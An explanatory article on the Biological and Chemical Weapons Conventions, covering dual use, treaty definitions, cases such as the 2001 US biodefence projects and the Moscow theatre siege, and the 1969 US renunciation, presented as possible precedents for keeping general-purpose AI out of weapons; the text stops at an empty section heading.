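# The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions as precedents for keeping general-purpose AI out of weapons

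## What is dual-use science, and which treaties govern it?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) are treaties under which nearly every state has given up two classes of weapon. The BWC, which opened for signature in 1972, covers weapons made from germs or toxins (poisons that living things produce). The CWC, which opened for signature in 1993, covers weapons that harm through the toxic action of chemicals. Neither treaty bans the underlying science. Companies lawfully grow bacteria to make vaccines, and factories lawfully produce poisonous gases by the tonne, often with the same organisms, ingredients and machines that a weapons programme would need.

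Specialists in arms control call knowledge, material and equipment *dual use* when they can serve both peaceful and hostile purposes. This overlap causes most of the difficulty in the subject, because a government loses the benefits of a dual-use thing if it bans it, but gives would-be weapon makers a lawful excuse for having it if it doesn't.

### A fermenter and a gas

A fermenter is a vessel in which microbes grow under controlled conditions. *Dual-Use Biological Equipment* (Shea, 2004), a briefing for the United States Congress, describes home brewers fermenting beer in anything from a five-gallon plastic bucket to a temperature-controlled steel pot. Drug companies use fermenters to grow the modified microbes from which they extract insulin, and other firms grow a bacterium that farmers spray as a pesticide. Manufacturers of anthrax vaccine need fermenters, as would someone who wanted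 anthrax for a weapon. An inspector who looked only at the tank would have trouble telling these uses apart.

Governments have used size to decide which fermenters need an export licence. When Shea wrote, American rules required one for fermenters of more than 100 litres. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2022), which a group of exporting countries uses to coordinate licensing, starts at 20 litres and advises governments to alert industry to bulk orders of smaller ones. Size is a reasonable basis for choosing which sales to examine, but governments cannot use it to tell peaceful tanks from hostile ones, since a commercial brewery's tanks are far larger than either threshold. Ronald Atlas, then president of the American Society for Microbiology, told a Senate subcommittee in 2001 that licensing equipment inside the United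 States would not work because no practical rule could cover ordinary flasks and home-brewing bottles.

Chlorine is the standard example of dual use in chemistry. On 22 April 1915 German forces released around 160 tonnes of it against Allied lines near the Belgian town of Ypres. Modern chemical warfare began there, according to *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, a brief from the European Union's institute for security studies (EUISS). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the CWC, still classes chlorine as a choking agent. Its *What is a Chemical Weapon?* lists chlorine beside phosgene, another gas used in the First World War. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* describes chlorine as "in very wide industrial use around the world" and adds that attackers have used it as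 a weapon again in recent times. CDC's *Phosgene*, a fact sheet from the American public health agency, gives phosgene's military code name, CG, and calls it a major industrial chemical for making plastics and pesticides.

Banning sarin by name would barely affect industry because the nerve agent has almost no peaceful use, but banning chlorine that way would be absurd because it has many. The two conventions therefore judge a substance mainly by the purpose for which someone holds it, so they can forbid a weapon without taking the chemical off the market.

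### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

After the gas attacks of the First World War, states signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, the first general treaty on these weapons. It prohibited the use in war of poisonous gases and extended the prohibition to "bacteriological methods of warfare". Bijl, Cürük and Ding point out in *The INTENT Framework*, a proposal for strengthening the BWC, that the Protocol left states free to develop, produce and stockpile the weapons.

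Many governments also signed the Protocol "with hefty reservations", according to Lena Trabucco, a scholar of military affairs at the University of Copenhagen, writing for the Hoover Institution. Britain, France and the Soviet Union, for instance, reserved the right to respond in kind if an enemy used such weapons first. In practice, the Protocol was therefore a promise not to use them first, and states that planned to retaliate still needed weapons of their own. Britain, a party to the Protocol, and the United States, which had signed but did not ratify until 1975, both ran biological weapons programmes during the Second World War. According to Bijl and colleagues, that work and the Cold War testing that followed showed how much airborne infection mattered, and governments came to see germ weapons as weapons of mass destruction in their own right during this period.

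For decades diplomats negotiated over chemical and biological weapons together, as the Protocol had covered both. In 1968 Britain proposed negotiating a separate treaty on biological weapons first. The Soviet Union and its allies objected, arguing that this would reduce the pressure to ban chemical weapons. President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in 1969. The Soviet Union and its allies dropped their objection in 1971. The BWC opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. The United Nations disarmament office's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) calls it the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction.

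Those who had worried about the chemical half had some reason to. The parties to the BWC committed to keep negotiating about chemical weapons, and the negotiations took another twenty years. OPCW's *Status of Participation in the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018) records that the Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating body in Geneva, adopted the text on 3 September 1992. States began signing in January 1993, and the treaty entered into force on 29 April 1997.

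The CWC took longer to agree than the BWC, but it is a much stronger treaty. It has an international organisation, the OPCW, with its own inspectors, while the BWC has none. BWC members meet at review conferences, fill in yearly declarations about their own laboratories and share the cost of a small support unit in Geneva. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on a protocol that would have added binding checks, but the talks collapsed in 2001.

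### Who has joined, and who has not

Almost every state belongs to both treaties. The CWC has 193 parties, a figure that TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* repeated in November 2026. Published counts for the BWC differ by one. UNODA and *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, give 189. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, gives 190 after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025. UNODA's list of states outside the treaty includes neither newcomer, so the difference appears to be a record-keeping discrepancy. The table uses the UN's count for the BWC and, for the CWC, the count from the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group.

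| Treaty | Parties | Signed but not ratified | Neither signed nor joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWC | 189 | Egypt, Haiti, Somalia, Syria | Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea, Israel |
| CWC | 193 | Israel | Egypt, North Korea, South Sudan |

BWC membership costs little, so money does not explain why some states remain outside the convention. UNODA estimates that it would cost Djibouti, Eritrea or Somalia $21 each, and Israel, the most expensive case, $11,922. Several of the poorer non-members have more likely not joined because their parliaments or foreign ministries have more urgent business.

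In the Middle East, by contrast, states stay out as a matter of policy. Egypt and Israel belong to neither convention, though Israel has signed only the chemical one and Egypt only the biological one. Egypt has long tied its position to Israel's refusal to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) reprints a paper on the gaps in the OPCW's membership, which the OPCW prepared for a UN conference on ridding the region of all weapons of mass destruction.

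North Korea is a party to the BWC but has never signed the CWC. Syria joined the CWC but has not ratified the BWC, and its record is a warning against reading too much into membership totals. It used chemical weapons, failed to cooperate fully with inspectors and lost some of its rights as a member. Russia belongs to both treaties. In November 2026 the British government, in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, called Russia the gravest threat to the CWC and accused its forces of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. Britain is a party to this dispute, but it bases the accusation on a Ukrainian investigation whose methods it says the OPCW's staff have endorsed.

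### Why the treaties come up in debates about AI

General-purpose AI, meaning a system that can do many kinds of task, is dual use because a model that writes software for a hospital can also write software for a missile. People who want to keep such systems out of weapons have therefore looked for cases in which states banned a weapon but kept the science behind it. Biology and chemistry appear to supply two. Drug companies still grow microbes and industry still makes chlorine, while almost every government has renounced biological and chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention even commits its members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful biology.

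Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, studied both regimes, alongside nuclear and export-control agreements, for lessons that could apply to an AI agreement. One lesson is that the OPCW gives states a reason to join beyond the ban itself by supporting its members' peaceful chemistry. They also argue that inspections have been vital to the OPCW and that the lack of them has undermined the BWC. Trabucco argues from the chemical case that a rule backed by a capable institution can become a taboo, a shared view that using the weapon is wrong in itself.

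Biology and chemistry have flourished under the two conventions, but it is much harder to establish that the weapons disappeared. The Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* notes that the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary governments, ran a huge offensive programme after ratifying it. Civilian biology can thrive even while a state is breaking the ban, so its success is not evidence that the ban held.

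Trabucco also doubts that AI resembles chemistry closely enough. She argues that chemical agents "could be clearly identified and banned", whereas AI is a collection of techniques, many from civilian industry, and algorithms leave few physical traces. Her point about AI is strong, but her point about chemical agents fits sarin better than chlorine, which no one could ban and which becomes a weapon only through how its owner uses it. In this respect, AI is more like chlorine than sarin.

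The argument from precedent concerns whether states could write for AI itself the kind of rule they wrote for germs and poisons. It is easy to confuse with discussions of AI as a tool for making biological weapons or for catching those who make them. Bijl and colleagues, for example, conclude that a germ designed with the help of AI would still fall under the BWC, since the treaty's ban depends on purpose, not technique. SIPRI reports that in 2025 the United States invited other countries to join an initiative that would use AI to monitor compliance with the BWC.

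### "No weapons" and "no military use"

The argument that the BWC and the CWC are precedents for AI often conflates two claims that need separate defence. One is that states can keep a science out of weapons, and the other is that they can keep it away from armed forces altogether. The treaties are evidence only about the first claim, because neither bans armies from doing biology or chemistry.

Common definitions of dual use help blur the difference between military use and use in weapons. Shea defines dual-use equipment as having both civilian and military uses, while the OPCW contrasts peaceful uses with use in weapons. Under Shea's definition, anything an army does with a fermenter counts as suspect. Yet his own examples include biodefence research, which uses the same equipment to develop detectors, vaccines and treatments for dangerous germs. Much of that research is military, but none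 of it is weapons development.

The treaties distinguish permitted research from prohibited research by its purpose, as Fort Detrick in Maryland illustrates. The American army researched biological weapons there until Nixon ended the programme. An army medical institute at the same base now studies many of the most dangerous infections to protect people from them. The army was in charge both before and after the BWC, but the law required it to stop working towards weapons.

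In 1986, BWC members agreed to exchange information about their activities. Their declarations, due each April, cover biodefence research programmes, vaccine factories and high-containment laboratories. States ask one another to report military work of this kind because they regard it as lawful and want to be sure that it serves its stated purpose. The CWC also expressly permits military uses of toxic chemicals that do not depend on poisoning anyone. Armies disinfect drinking water with chlorine, for example, and fuel some rockets with highly toxic liquids.

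No army gave up biology or chemistry under these treaties, so they don't support a ban on all military use of AI. For the same reason, the common objection that no army will ever give up AI doesn't count against using the treaties as a precedent. A rule modeled on the conventions would let armed forces use AI to translate documents or schedule repairs, but would have to specify which further uses amount to weaponization, meaning turning a system into something that people make or hold to do harm.

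The BWC allows militaries to do defensive biological research, and this has made compliance harder to judge. A laboratory that tests a vaccine against anthrax needs anthrax and the equipment to grow it, and military laboratories often work in secret. To an outsider, this can look very much like the early stages of a weapon.

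## What do the two conventions forbid, and what do they leave legal?

The BWC has no list of forbidden germs, so it can permit anthrax in one laboratory and forbid it in another. Under Article I, whether an agent counts as a weapon depends on its purpose, type and quantity. Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion, though the phrase appears in neither convention. Article II of the CWC contains the same rule at greater length. In 1998 the Harvard Sussex Program, an academic group that studies biological and chemical weapons, proposed a further convention that would make producing them a crime. The proposal took its definitions from the two existing treaties and so kept the criterion (The CBW Conventions Bulletin, 1998).

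### Article I of the BWC

The article begins with a promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep the things it then describes. The promise binds a country at war, even if an enemy has just attacked it with germs. At a review conference in 2006, the members of the BWC declared that reservations to the older Geneva Protocol concerning retaliation were "totally incompatible" with the BWC. The United Nations' *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011) reprints the declaration.

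Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not list "use" among the acts it forbids. Britain had wanted an express ban on use, and its government told Parliament in November 1971 that the final draft went "a considerable way" to meet its wishes (Hansard, 1971). Iran proposed adding the word in 1996, but many states refused, according to Jozef Goldblat's *The Biological Weapons Convention - An overview* (1997). They feared that other provisions would come up for renegotiation, and that any state which rejected the amendment would seem to condone germ warfare in some cases. Members have settled for declaring that hostile use is "effectively a violation" of Article I, since nobody can use a weapon without first having it.

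The BWC restricts "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins whatever their origin or method of production". Britain's first draft covered only living agents that infect or infest their victims. Sweden proposed adding toxins in April 1970, Italy agreed, and Britain accepted an American amendment to that effect in July. NZPA-Reuter's *GERM WARFARE Britain Accepts U.S. Amendment* gave puffer fish poison and snake venom as examples. The CWC also covers toxins because they poison the body chemically and don't multiply in it as germs do.

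Everything in the list is lawful unless it is "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. A stock can be unlawful because of either its type or its quantity. A tonne of an ordinary vaccine strain may be too much, and a single gram of something may be unlawful if it has no peaceful use. The word "justification" means the holder needs a reason for having the stock. Under a ban based only on hostile intent, accusers would have had to prove what the holder was thinking.

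In practice, the holder seldom has to give anyone that reason. Goldblat points out that the parties have never agreed how much of any agent is needed for a given purpose, and that the treaty does not require them to declare what they hold. Inspectors also cannot account for quantities of germs as they do for uranium, because a few cells can grow into a large culture within days.

The permitted purposes are "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful". Goldblat sets out how diplomats explained the first two words during the negotiations. "Prophylactic" covers medical work such as diagnosis, treatment and immunisation. "Protective" covers masks, protective clothing, air and water filters, detectors and decontamination equipment. It does not cover keeping agents for defence in the wider military sense, which includes deterrence and retaliation. An army may therefore keep a little anthrax to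 test its masks, but not to deter an attack. Nobody defined "other peaceful purposes". Goldblat assumes that the words include scientific experiments, and they must also include the brewing and pesticide manufacture already under way when the treaty opened for signature.

A separate paragraph of Article I forbids "weapons, equipment or means of delivery" designed to spread these agents in war or for other hostile purposes. The negotiators didn't define this hardware or list any permitted purposes for it. When Switzerland ratified the treaty, it reserved the right to decide for itself which items the paragraph covered. The United States objected that no state could decide this alone, and proposed that an item be banned if its design shows that it could have no other use, or that its makers intended it to be capable of the banned use. Goldblat doubts that many items would meet this test. A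 bomb that scatters bacteria would meet it, but a crop sprayer would not, even though someone could fill it with anthrax.

### Article II of the CWC

The CWC, written two decades later, defines most of what the BWC leaves undefined. Article II defines a chemical weapon as any of three things, "together or separately": toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, munitions specifically designed to release such chemicals, and equipment specifically designed for use with those munitions. Because each counts on its own, an empty shell built to spread sarin is a chemical weapon.

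The CWC defines a toxic chemical as one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its chemical action on life processes. The definition is wide enough to cover chlorine, tear gas, and most medicines at a high enough dose. It omits harm to plants, so it excludes weedkillers unless they also poison people or animals. The CWC mentions herbicides as a method of warfare only in its preamble. BWC members, by contrast, have declared that their treaty covers agents that attack crops.

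The convention exempts toxic chemicals intended for "purposes not prohibited" from this definition, as long as their types and quantities fit those purposes. Article II lists the purposes under four headings.

| Purpose not prohibited | Example |
|---|---|
| Industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes | Making plastics from phosgene |
| Protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons | Testing a gas mask against a nerve agent |
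| Military purposes that do not depend on using toxicity as a method of warfare | Fuelling a rocket with a poisonous liquid |
| Law enforcement, including domestic riot control | Dispersing a crowd with tear gas |

The CWC's allowance for military purposes lets a weapon contain a toxic chemical, so long as it does not harm by poisoning. TNT is poisonous, but an artillery shell full of it kills by blast and fragments, so the shell isn't a chemical weapon. White phosphorus is a harder case. The CWC allows armies to burn it to make smoke screens and light up a battlefield. Its burns are horrific, but the CWC doesn't count burning as poisoning. Other laws of war limit its use as an incendiary near civilians. A white phosphorus round would become a chemical weapon if a commander fired it to disable people with its toxic smoke.

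The BWC has no separate exemption for military purposes, so an army may work with germs only for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful" purposes. Vaccine research for soldiers clearly qualifies. Civilian institutions are not exempt from the ban either. Article IV requires each member to prevent banned activity by anyone on its territory or under its control, including private companies. The Soviet programme was as unlawful in the laboratories of Biopreparat, its nominally civilian branch, as on military bases.

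### One toxin, three quantities

Botulinum toxin, which certain bacteria produce, is among the most poisonous substances known. Doctors inject minute doses to relax muscle spasms, and cosmetic clinics use it to smooth wrinkles. A standard vial of the best-known brand contains less than a billionth of a gram of the active toxin. Both conventions cover the toxin, since it is a biological toxin and a toxic chemical. They still permit a clinic to hold the vial because the purpose is medical, the type is made for injection, and the amount matches the number of patients.

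Suppose an army institute now asks for a gram. No clinic could need that much, since a gram would fill more than a billion vials. The request could still be lawful, because vaccine makers have traditionally grown the toxin itself and inactivated it with formaldehyde, and an institute planning to immunise a large force could need far more than a hospital does. The institute's military ownership isn't evidence either way. To judge whether a gram is justified, an outsider would have to see the vaccine plan, the number of people to be immunised and the losses in processing.

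Very large stockpiles are easy to recognise as exceeding peaceful needs. Iraq, which had signed the BWC but not yet ratified it, made about 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin before the 1991 Gulf War and loaded roughly half into weapons. No medical or vaccination programme could use that much.

The type of agent can settle whether a holding is legal when the quantity doesn't. A clinic that gives injections has no use for a toxin dried and milled into particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across, the size that lodges deep in the lungs. A laboratory might still hold a trace of the powder to test a detector, but the form and amount together would make a jar of it hard to explain. The criterion gives clear answers in extreme cases, but between them the judgment depends on the holder's own explanation.

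### Agents that nobody had invented

A treaty that banned weapons by name would not cover new ones. The Novichok nerve agents show how the criterion avoids this problem. Soviet chemists developed them in secret, and the CWC's lists of chemicals for declaration and inspection did not include them in 2018, when someone used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The agent was already a chemical weapon under the treaty, whoever used it, because assassination is not a permitted purpose. In 2019, members added the Novichoks to the lists to bring them under routine checks, without needing to amend the ban itself.

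The same question arises about DNA that companies now make to order from a digital sequence, a service that didn't exist in 1972. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Alexanian, Berman and colleagues, 2026) argues that both treaties apply to DNA made this way. Its main evidence is the BWC's phrase "whatever their origin or method of production", which has a close counterpart in the CWC. The paper adds that courts and lawyers commonly interpret general treaty terms in light of later technology, as the International Court of Justice did in its opinion on nuclear weapons when it held that the law of war applied to every kind of weapon.

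Member states said much the same at their 2006 conference, where they agreed that Article I of the BWC covers agents and toxins that people create or alter artificially, "as well as their components", and that it applies to all relevant developments in science. Alexanian and colleagues cite a group of OPCW experts, meeting between 2011 and 2013, who concluded that "production by synthesis" should include any process for forming a chemical substance, so a factory that uses modified microbes to produce a toxin is still subject to the CWC's rules.

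The argument is very strong for a virus or toxin that someone builds from ordered DNA, but weaker for the DNA alone. A short strand makes nobody ill, and a vaccine developer and a weapon maker could order the same one. Under the criterion, only the customer's purpose separates the two orders, which is why Alexanian and colleagues want suppliers to check the customer as well as the sequence.

The conventions' rules are based on purpose, so they can cover an agent that doesn't yet exist. Anyone who hopes to copy the treaties for AI will want this feature above all, because AI changes faster than diplomats can draft. But only someone who knows what an agent is for can apply such a rule, and Goldblat writes that hostile intentions, "like any other intentions, cannot be verified".

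### The research ban that Britain proposed

Britain presented its first full draft of the BWC in Geneva on 10 July 1969. Under the text given in CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019), part of a chronology of chemical and biological warfare, parties would have promised not to produce or acquire agents with no "independent peaceful justification", and "not to conduct, assist or permit research aimed at production" of that kind.

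The clause would have applied only to research aimed at making a weapon, so a scientist could still have studied plague in order to cure it. It would have made a weapons programme illegal from its first experiment.

The final text omits the clause and does not mention research. It stems from a draft that the Soviet Union put forward in March 1971, and UNODA records that the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical versions on 5 August that year. Goldblat suggests that one reason for the omission may have been the difficulty of distinguishing civilian from military research, and defensive from offensive military research.

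The negotiators gave up less by dropping the ban on research than it might seem, because the final text includes the word "develop", which the British draft of 1969 lacked. A state that is working to turn a germ into a usable weapon is developing it, and breaks the treaty before any production starts. The negotiators dropped the ban on the earlier stage, where scientists are still finding out whether something would work. In biology the two stages are hard to separate. A team can develop a warfare agent in an ordinary research laboratory, as Goldblat notes, and a factory could then produce it in quantity quite quickly.

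The omission has affected how governments read their obligations. American policy dates from a memorandum of 25 November 1969, in which Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, allowed research into the "offensive aspects" of biological agents where necessary to work out defences. Enemark's *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* traces what followed. A 1975 memorandum approved "vulnerability studies". In 1989 David Huxsoll, commander of the army's medical institute at Fort Detrick, still told the Senate that the BWC prohibited research to make microbes more virulent, more stable or easier to spread. By 2004 the deputy director of a new biodefence centre was summarising its planned work as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse".

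Enemark remarks that the same words would describe an offensive programme. He also notes that the State Department, in a 2005 report accusing China of breaking the BWC, expressed concern that Chinese military scientists had published studies of how stable bacteria are in the air. He is right to see a double standard. The American centre's work would have been lawful if its purpose was what officials said it was, but China could say the same of its own work.

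### Three secret projects

On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* disclosed three biodefence projects that the US government had kept secret. They strained the defensive exception more than any other work whose details are public in a country that openly accepts the treaty. Enemark cautions that nearly everything known about them comes from the same three journalists, although the Pentagon confirmed parts of the story.

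Two of the projects concerned agents and how to make them. In Project Bacchus, in 1999 and 2000, the Defense Department built a small germ factory in Nevada from parts that anyone could buy. It wanted to know whether terrorists could do this unnoticed, and whether a small plant gives off signs that would help someone find it. The plant made two pounds of harmless bacteria that behave like anthrax, dried into particles small enough to inhale. Project Jefferson was a plan to make at most a gram of an anthrax strain that Russian scientists had created by inserting genes from a related bacterium. The scientists had reported in 1997 that the strain killed hamsters given Russia's standard vaccine. The United States had asked Russia for a sample and not received one, and the Defense Department wanted to test the American vaccine against the strain.

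In the remaining project, Clear Vision, the Central Intelligence Agency had contractors build and test a Soviet-designed bomblet, a small bomb that a warhead would release to scatter bacteria. The agency feared that the design was for sale abroad, and built its own after failing to buy one. The contractors filled it with harmless stand-ins for germs and studied its fall in a wind tunnel. Intelligence officials said the model had no fuse and could not have worked as a weapon.

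The White House spokesman called the work "fully in accordance" with the BWC. The Pentagon's spokeswoman said it had gone through legal review and congressional briefings, and that the department had not yet made the new anthrax and would wait until its reviews were complete. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former chief lawyer of the American arms control agency, called the government's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation". *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) quotes a European official who thought Washington would have been the first to complain if another country had done such work. The official expected other governments to excuse their own programmes more easily from then on.

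Enemark tests each project against the wording of Article I and reaches different answers. He finds Jefferson the easiest to defend, because he thinks a gram of a known threat, made to check a vaccine, serves a protective purpose. One could object that a germ designed to beat a vaccine is of a type with no peaceful use in any amount, but he finds that reading less fair. The defence depends heavily on the small amount and on the Russian publication, without which American scientists would have been inventing the threat they meant to guard against.

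He considers Project Bacchus legally doubtful. The bacteria were harmless and the purpose was plausible, so the paragraph on agents poses little problem. But the paragraph on hardware applies if the plant counts as "equipment" designed for hostile use. A good reply is that a fermenter and a dryer bought on the open market are no more designed for war than a brewery is, though a plant assembled to imitate a terrorist's is harder to classify.

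Enemark thinks Clear Vision is the project most likely to have broken the treaty. Some government lawyers had argued beforehand that the tests were lawful because nobody intended to attack anyone. That argument would be sound for a germ, since a peaceful purpose can justify holding one. But the paragraph on hardware has no such exception and covers things "designed" for hostile use. Enemark compares the bomblet to a rifle that someone uses to stir paint, which is still designed to fire bullets. James Leonard, who had led the American team that negotiated the BWC, gave the practical reason for the stricter wording. If states could build delivery devices for defensive study, they could build every component of a weapon on the same grounds.

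The government's best reply was that a device without a fuse isn't a weapon. The missing fuse is relevant, but the treaty also bans "means of delivery", and the tests were meant to show how well this device worked as one. Enemark suggests that the lawyers may have been confident because officials had in mind the American statute that implements the BWC, which does exempt delivery systems for protective purposes. On the treaty's wording, Enemark and Leonard have the better case.

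No government took the matter further. Brugger found that European governments said nothing about it in public, and the attacks of 11 September soon dominated diplomacy. Leonard himself predicted that little would come of it, because arguable breaches rarely become big issues unless some state has a separate reason to raise them.

### Tear gas

The CWC treats riot control agents as a separate category. It defines them as chemicals, not on the treaty's lists, that quickly irritate the senses or disable people and whose effects wear off soon after exposure ends. Tear gas meets the definition, and police may use it on crowds at home. But in Article I each member promises not to use riot control agents "as a method of warfare", so soldiers may not use tear gas against an enemy in battle. *Information About the Convention*, from NACWC, the authority that administers the treaty in India, gives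 tear gas as its example of this ban.

Some American officers have complained that the ban on using tear gas in war leaves soldiers with only lethal options. Supporters of the ban point out that American forces in Vietnam used the gas to drive fighters out of bunkers and tunnels into the open, where gunfire and bombs could reach them, so it often made killing easier. Using it also risks escalation, because soldiers who see a cloud drifting towards them can't tell tear gas from a nerve agent and may answer with something worse.

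The United States accepts the CWC's ban on using riot control agents as a "method of warfare" but reads the phrase narrowly. An order that President Ford signed in 1975 lets its forces use these agents defensively in war to save lives, such as by controlling rioting prisoners or rescuing downed aircrew. When the Senate approved the CWC in 1997, it insisted that the order stay in force. Using the agents on prisoners is easier to defend, since keeping order in a camp resembles policing. Rescuing a pilot from enemy troops looks much more like combat, and US allies have generally read the ban more strictly.

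Britain and the United States accuse Russian forces of using tear gas to clear trenches in Ukraine. The dispute is about facts more than law, because this would be unlawful on any reading of the Chemical Weapons Convention, including the American one. Russia denies the charge and accuses Ukraine of the same. In November 2024 the OPCW reported finding CS, a common tear gas, in a grenade shell and soil from a Ukrainian trench, but its mission did not assign blame.

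The general purpose criterion also applies to stocks. A government that says its tear gas is for riots must hold it in types that suit riots, such as hand grenades and canisters. Mortar rounds with a range of several kilometres are hard to justify as police equipment.

### Drugs that incapacitate

Anaesthetics and sedatives act on the brain, and a government might hope to use them to put an armed group to sleep. They are toxic chemicals under Article II, because the definition includes chemicals that cause temporary incapacitation. The strongest are not riot control agents, since their effects can last for hours and a slightly larger dose can stop a person's breathing. The CWC clearly bans armies from using them in battle. Whether police may use them is disputed, because the exemption for law enforcement "including" domestic riot control implies that other uses are covered too, and lawyers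 often cite execution by lethal injection as an example.

The question became urgent in October 2002, when Chechen militants seized a Moscow theatre with more than 800 hostages inside. After three days, Russian security forces pumped an aerosol into the ventilation and stormed the building. More than 120 hostages died, nearly all from the drug and the poor medical care that followed. The Russian health minister said the aerosol was based on fentanyl, a powerful opioid, and denied that the state had used any substance the conventions ban. British government scientists later found traces of two related opioids, carfentanil and remifentanil, in samples from survivors.

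Russia's argument had some basis, since freeing hostages is law enforcement and the militants had explosives. The European Court of Human Rights, ruling in 2011 on a complaint by survivors and relatives, accepted the decision to use the gas but condemned the planning of the rescue. The court was applying human rights law, so it did not have to decide what the CWC allows.

Critics relied on the other half of the general purpose criterion, which requires the type and quantity of a chemical to fit its lawful purpose. Nobody can control the dose each person breathes in a crowded hall. Someone beside a vent takes in far more than someone at the back, and an opioid that barely sedates one hostage may kill another. Critics therefore considered an aerosol of such drugs the wrong type of chemical for law enforcement, whatever the police intend. They also worried that a police exemption would let states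 develop, produce and stockpile the drugs and devices for spreading them, and so have a chemical arsenal ready for war.

In December 2021 the members of the CWC voted 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, to adopt the understanding that spraying drugs which act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with the law enforcement purposes that the convention permits. Russia and China were among the opponents, who argued that the legal and technical questions remained open and that members should have decided by consensus. The decision covers only aerosols, so it does not address drugs that police deliver by dart or injection, and hospitals may still stock opioids of this kind for surgery.

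## Why did states agree to give these weapons up?

Most states that joined the two conventions had no biological or chemical weapons to give up, so the few that did provide better evidence about motives. The United States renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, more than two years before the BWC opened for signature. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) points out that most of the documents behind that decision are now public, while Russia still keeps the equivalent Soviet ones secret.

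Some historians think governments gave up these weapons because they had little military value. Others put more weight on a taboo against using them, or on pressure from scientists and the chemical industry. These explanations are compatible, so the argument is mostly about how much each one mattered.

### The review of 1969

When Nixon took office in January 1969, the public already distrusted the American programme. Thousands of sheep had died near an army proving ground in Utah in March 1968 after a test of nerve agent, and American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. On 30 April 1969 Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, asked Kissinger for a review by the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president on foreign and defence policy. Laird expected criticism to grow, according to the declassified memorandum reproduced in *The Nixon Administration's Decision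 to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001). Public hostility therefore explains why the review happened but not its outcome, since a government facing criticism can also defend its programme or hide it better.

National Security Council staff reported in October that the United States had "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" on these weapons. Nixon said publicly the following month that nobody had reviewed the subject for more than fifteen years.

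Laird also wanted officials to stop using the abbreviation "CBW", for chemical and biological warfare. He told his staff that it lumped together two separate programmes, according to a summary in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, the State Department's list of papers from the review. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policies on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), the main report to the NSC, makes the same point in its introduction. Once officials had separated the two, they could ask whether the United States needed biological weapons, whatever it decided about chemical ones.

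Gas had a clear military role. It acts within minutes or hours, and it forces the other side into masks and heavy suits, which slow soldiers down. If that side can't retaliate with gas, only its soldiers are slowed. Commanders could not count on biological weapons to stop an advance, because germs take days to make anyone ill, sunlight and weather kill them at unpredictable rates, and a contagious disease may spread to the attacker's own troops.

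The American nuclear arsenal also made germ weapons look unnecessary as a deterrent. William Safire, one of Nixon's speechwriters, later recalled the president saying that he would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Britain had ended its offensive work on germs and gas in the 1950s, while building a nuclear force.

Most of the government came to support giving up biological weapons. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, wrote to Kissinger on 22 October to support a scientific panel's recommendation to renounce offensive biological warfare and destroy the stocks. By 17 November a State Department official was advising the secretary of state to back Laird, who wanted to limit research to defence and guarding against technological surprise. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, were the main holdouts.

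The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), sent by Kissinger, sets out the president's decisions. The United States would give up all biological warfare, including the use of agents that sicken people without killing them, and would plan the disposal of its stocks. It would keep its chemical weapons to deter attack and to retaliate, but would not use lethal or incapacitating gas first. That promise did not cover tear gas or herbicides. The army would keep its defensive research.

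The best evidence for the military-value explanation is that Nixon gave up germ weapons but kept gas, for which the military had a use. Most of the public anger concerned chemicals, above all those in Utah and Vietnam, so a president acting mainly from revulsion, or to calm the public, would have had more reason to give up gas. But the taboo on gas has mostly been against using it, and Nixon did extend the American promise not to use it first.

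Toxins were a borderline case, and Nixon's announcement did not mention them. Michael Guhin, of Kissinger's staff, reported in December that the stockpile included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of a bacterial poison that incapacitates people. The Joint Chiefs thought only the incapacitating poison was worth more research. Nixon renounced toxins as well in February 1970. They had little value, and keeping them would have given foreign governments reason to doubt his earlier promise, because a factory that grows bacteria for their poison looks much like one that grows them as weapons.

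### The fear that others would copy them

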